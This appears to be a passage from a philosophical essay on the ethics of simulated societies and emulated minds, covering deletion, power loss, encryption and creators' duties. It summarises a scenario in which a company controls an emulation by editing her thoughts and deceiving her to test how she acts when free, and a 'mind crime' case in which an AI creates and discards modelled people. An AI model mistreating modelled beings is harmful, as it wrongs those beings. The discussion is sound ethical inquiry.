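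Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem of destroying minds. A company that saves every version of Emma has to decide how often to save her and what will eventually happen to the copies. If it runs them all, it creates many more people it could mistreat. Storage does let a creator who can't treat a mind well now keep it and make amends later, a clear advantage that Bostrom and Shulman mention in connection with early AI systems.

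### Five simulated people against one

In *Reality+*, Chalmers says we must not kill five simulated people to free the computing power that would save a person named Fred, because he thinks full simulations of human beings are conscious in much the same way as we are. In a 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, *David Chalmers on Reality+*, he also objects to creating such people indiscriminately and turning them off.

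He admits that refusing to trade a few computer processes for a human life may seem unreasonable. So he asks us to imagine that we are the simulated ones, and to consider whether our simulators could acceptably kill five of us to save one of them. He thinks we would say no, even if they had the power to do it. He applies the same test to the claims that people in the outermost world matter more and that people in short simulations matter less.

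The test works well against somebody who agrees that the five are conscious but thinks they live in the wrong place, but it doesn't help against Seth. When we imagine that we are simulated, we still know that we are conscious, so we are assuming that simulated people can be. Seth could accept Chalmers's verdict about such people and still doubt that a computer could ever contain any.

In Fred's case, there is at least a life in exchange. An outsider who burns the brick for warmth has no such excuse. Nor can they claim self-defence, because a sealed society threatens nobody. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's makers can hardly claim self-defence even if she becomes dangerous, since they knew the danger when they made her.

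### If the history exists anyway

Someone could argue that deleting the society harms nobody. The program and its starting state fix everything that happens in it, so the baker's whole life exists as a mathematical object, as the digits of pi do. Switching off a computer that is printing pi does not affect the digits it has yet to print. On this view, running the brick only displays the baker's life, and burning the brick stops the display without harming the baker.

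This argument applies well to the brick because nothing from outside alters the society's course. The comparison with a film fits poorly, since nobody is watching. If running the brick only displays lives and nobody sees the display, running it achieves nothing.

The argument also excuses too much. If a run makes no difference to whether the baker lives, it presumably makes no difference to whether anyone suffers, so the agency's simulated torture would be innocent too. A murderer could likewise say that the rest of his victim's life exists in the equations for a world where the gun jammed. A defender of the argument can't escape this by replying that a shooting leaves a corpse and a deleted simulation leaves nothing behind, because murder would still be harmful if the murderer could vaporise his victim and everyone who knew her.

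The abstract history may well exist, and nobody can show that it doesn't. But its existence doesn't settle what happens to the baker. Similarly, a hiker who leaves a man to die isn't excused by believing that a rescuer on a distant planet is saving the man's exact double. To conclude from the mathematics that deletion is harmless, one has to claim that abstract existence is enough for experience. Someone who believes that has no more reason to worry about their neighbors than about the brick's inhabitants.

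### Letting the battery run down

The brick's store of energy will eventually run out. An outsider who does nothing then lets the inhabitants die but doesn't kill them. Many people think this distinction matters, but it matters less when rescue is easy. If the memory survives without power, an outsider can let the brick stop and recharge it later. The loss of power is an emergency only if it also erases the memory.

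Keeping the brick running might be expensive, though the cost per inhabitant would be small. At the efficiency of Drexler's design, a brick of 1.4 billion people would use the energy in about 100,000 tonnes of petrol each year, or some 70 grams per inhabitant. A stranger who finds the brick probably doesn't have to ruin herself paying for its energy. The builders have a stronger duty, because they brought the inhabitants into existence and chose the size of the battery. Before starting a society, they should make sure they can keep it running, or at least store it safely.

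### Opening the brick

An outsider who can break the seal and read an unencrypted brick might want to help during a famine. She could add grain to the barns, which would prevent hunger. She could also let the famine run its course and then edit everybody's memories of it, but the hunger would still have happened, and the edit would deceive the people who went through it.

Gualeni suggests that creators with complete control could rewind a simulation and remove the suffering, so that the inhabitants would never have experienced it. This seems too optimistic. If the baker starved in the first run, a second run without famine gives someone a better life but doesn't make the first run painless. Gualeni himself makes this point about a simulation whose whole history exists at once, saying that editing it would only create another simulation. Rewinding may also delete everyone born after the point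 the builders return to.

Bradley and Saad's story about Emma shows how intervention can become abuse. A company wants Emma to share human goals, so it monitors her thoughts and deletes the unwelcome ones. It induces fear whenever she thinks along the wrong lines, until she stops. It tests how she would behave if free by convincing her that she has escaped, then wipes her memory. For office work, it restores her to a state in which she believes she has just napped after a nice holiday. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs in all, including confinement, exploitation and denying her any say in the rules that govern her.

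They argue that much of this treatment serves a real need. An unsafe emulation could endanger humanity, and a company can't easily find out how Emma would behave when free without making her think she is free. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such systems until someone resolves the conflict between making them safe and treating them well.

The seal protects outsiders from the society, so nobody has to brainwash its inhabitants. Confinement is harder to assess. Guards stop Emma when she asks to leave, whereas the inhabitants have a whole world to live in and may never suspect that there is anywhere else to go. But if their physicists found signs of an outside and the town voted to contact it, the seal would keep the inhabitants from something they actually wanted.

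The builders might try to avoid these wrongs by designing people who welcome such treatment. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious instrument whose makers design it to find ecstasy in plunging into the sun for science. Bradley and Saad reply that Emma couldn't start out with settled values like these, because the company has to shape them through the process that needs justifying. She can't consent to that process before it has produced someone able to consent, and her later consent isn't informed because the process involves deceiving her.

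### People inside a prediction

The builders of a simulated society could use it as a tool if they could read the results. A government might run the brick to find out how people respond to a new tax, then delete the society. Bostrom's term "mind crime" covers a less deliberate case, in which an AI creates morally significant beings within its own thinking and mistreats them.

The predictive models of people that Arbital's *Mindcrime* warns about are one example. Such a model can omit parts of the mind it predicts, and have different experiences, yet still be detailed enough to be a person. Statistical methods such as particle filters already run many simulated versions of a system and compare them with the evidence. An AI that did this with detailed models of people could create and discard far more people than there are human beings. It might also model whole alien civilisations, or possible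 future versions of itself.

One proposed safeguard is a test that a program passes only if it is definitely not a person. The test may return "don't know" as often as necessary, but if it always did, it would be safe and useless, because the AI still needs some way to predict people. A list of approved methods could also fail, since even an approved model of gravity might contain a computer that runs a person. The test might itself create people if it worked by running the program it was checking.

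Yudkowsky also worries that an AI might have to model human thinking in great detail to learn which programs we would regard as people, and so commit the wrong while finding out how to avoid it. In a discussion on Arbital, Christiano objects that an AI with even a basic understanding of Yudkowsky's views would know that he would dislike being simulated for a thousand years. It could avoid the obvious offences and ask human beings about borderline cases. This seems sensible for models that resemble whole human beings, but it is less reassuring for strange, partial models, where the AI may not recognise that a case is borderline.

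Sandberg proposes that researchers assume an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If they would give a mouse pain relief before an operation, they should do the equivalent for an emulated mouse. Bradley and Saad use a similar standard, on which a system merits moral consideration if the evidence suggests a non-negligible chance that it has moral interests. They add that taking an undue moral risk can be wrong even if it does no harm. So if Seth is right and the brick is empty, someone who burned it without checking may still have been reckless.

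Precaution is most attractive when it requires little sacrifice. A laboratory can usually avoid causing an emulation pain, or store it instead of deleting it when an experiment ends. Precaution is much less helpful when protecting something that might have a mind would mean letting a being that certainly has one die.

### A society nobody can read

An outsider can't tell whether the people in an encrypted brick are flourishing or in agony. She could replace the society with one she knows is happy, leave it alone, or end it in case it contains terrible suffering.

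Replacing the encrypted society with an unencrypted one would kill its present inhabitants. The idea appeals to people who want as much happiness as possible, because if encryption slows the computing by a factor of 4,000, the same computronium could support 4,000 people for every inhabitant it supports now. But few people would demolish an inhabited village to build a happier one, and Bradley and Saad's point that a gift to a stranger doesn't repair a theft from someone else applies here too.

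The case for leaving the society alone is that it may have encrypted itself for protection, much as people lock their doors. But even a society that wants no interference can contain people who need it. The adults of a town don't gain the right to torture its children by agreeing to do so, and someone who respects self-government for the sake of individuals has to care whether the town is oppressing them.

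People who fear the brick is a hell may think ending it is the lesser evil. Some lives are probably bad enough to justify this, but not knowing what a society is like isn't evidence that it is terrible. Chalmers's test applies here too. If people outside our universe couldn't see in, suspected that most sealed worlds contain more pain than pleasure, and destroyed ours to be safe, most of us would think they had done something dreadful.

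Secrecy is arguably evidence of suffering. Cryptographic methods might let a society prove that its people live decently without revealing anything else about them. Suppose conditions in four societies score 10, 4, −2 and −12, and outsiders know the scores but not which society has which. The average is 0, so the best society offers proof to avoid being treated as average. The remaining three average about −3, which gives the society at 4 a reason to offer proof too. The last two average −7, so the one at −2 may do the same if outsiders are willing to tolerate its score. Only the worst society stays silent, so outsiders can infer that conditions in any society that offers no proof are probably dreadful.

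This reasoning applies only to societies that know outsiders exist, can send them proof and expect a fair hearing. The brick's inhabitants have no way to send anything, and its builders may have chosen the encryption, so the inhabitants' silence should not be treated as a confession. If a society's rulers could offer proof but refused, their refusal might be evidence of abuse. But its people may have had no choice, and the fire would kill the victims along with the rulers.

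Outsiders may have better options than these. If the builders used ordinary homomorphic encryption and left the public key, outsiders could encrypt a helper and run it together with the society. Inside the encrypted computation, the helper could read the town's state, relieve a famine or let people end their own lives, but it couldn't report back. The outsiders would need to know how the builders had arranged the data and have great confidence in the helper. Christiano's signed homes would keep the helper out.

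The outsiders could also pause the brick. That would stop any suffering without killing anyone, and give them time to look for the key or design a trustworthy helper. But a pause that lasts until every copy has decayed is a deletion, so they would have to intend to restart the society and preserve it until then.

### What a creator owes

In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that simulators are gods in relation to the people they simulate. They exist outside the simulated space, can choose whether to launch its world, and may be able to pause, rewind or copy it. On his view, a simulator with all these powers could still be nobody special in his own world, such as a foolish teenager in his parents' basement.

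This raises the old problem of why a god would allow evil. If our world is a simulation, its creators either can't prevent its horrors or prefer not to. If they can't, Schwitzgebel calls them pathetic, and remarks that "A world with billions of genuinely conscious, suffering people needs a good user interface." If they can but don't, they look cruel or grossly irresponsible. He considers the traditional reply that this is the best possible world, but thinks nobody would conclude this from examining the world unless they already assumed its creator was good.

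Gualeni tries to find circumstances in which a benevolent civilisation could have made a world like ours. Perhaps ours was the first simulation to produce beings that matter, and its makers didn't foresee them. Perhaps they expected to gain knowledge valuable enough to justify the suffering. Or they may have forgotten the simulation and left it running unsupervised.

These excuses mostly fail for the builders of the brick. They know they are making people, so they can't claim surprise. A sealed brick sends nothing out, so they can't justify a famine inside it by what they learn from it. Forgetting about the inhabitants would be neglect. The builders also can't simply say they are unable to help, because they chose to leave out any means of helping.

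According to Schwitzgebel, creators owe benevolence to the people they create, because they are responsible for those people's existence and for how happy or miserable they are. Somebody who finds the brick has a weaker duty, though she shouldn't burn it and should probably recharge it if that is easy. The builders have to do most of what they owe before they seal the brick. They could leave out the worst diseases, store enough energy, and install a caretaker that the inhabitants can ask for help. If they can't provide decent lives without watching over the society, they shouldn't seal it.
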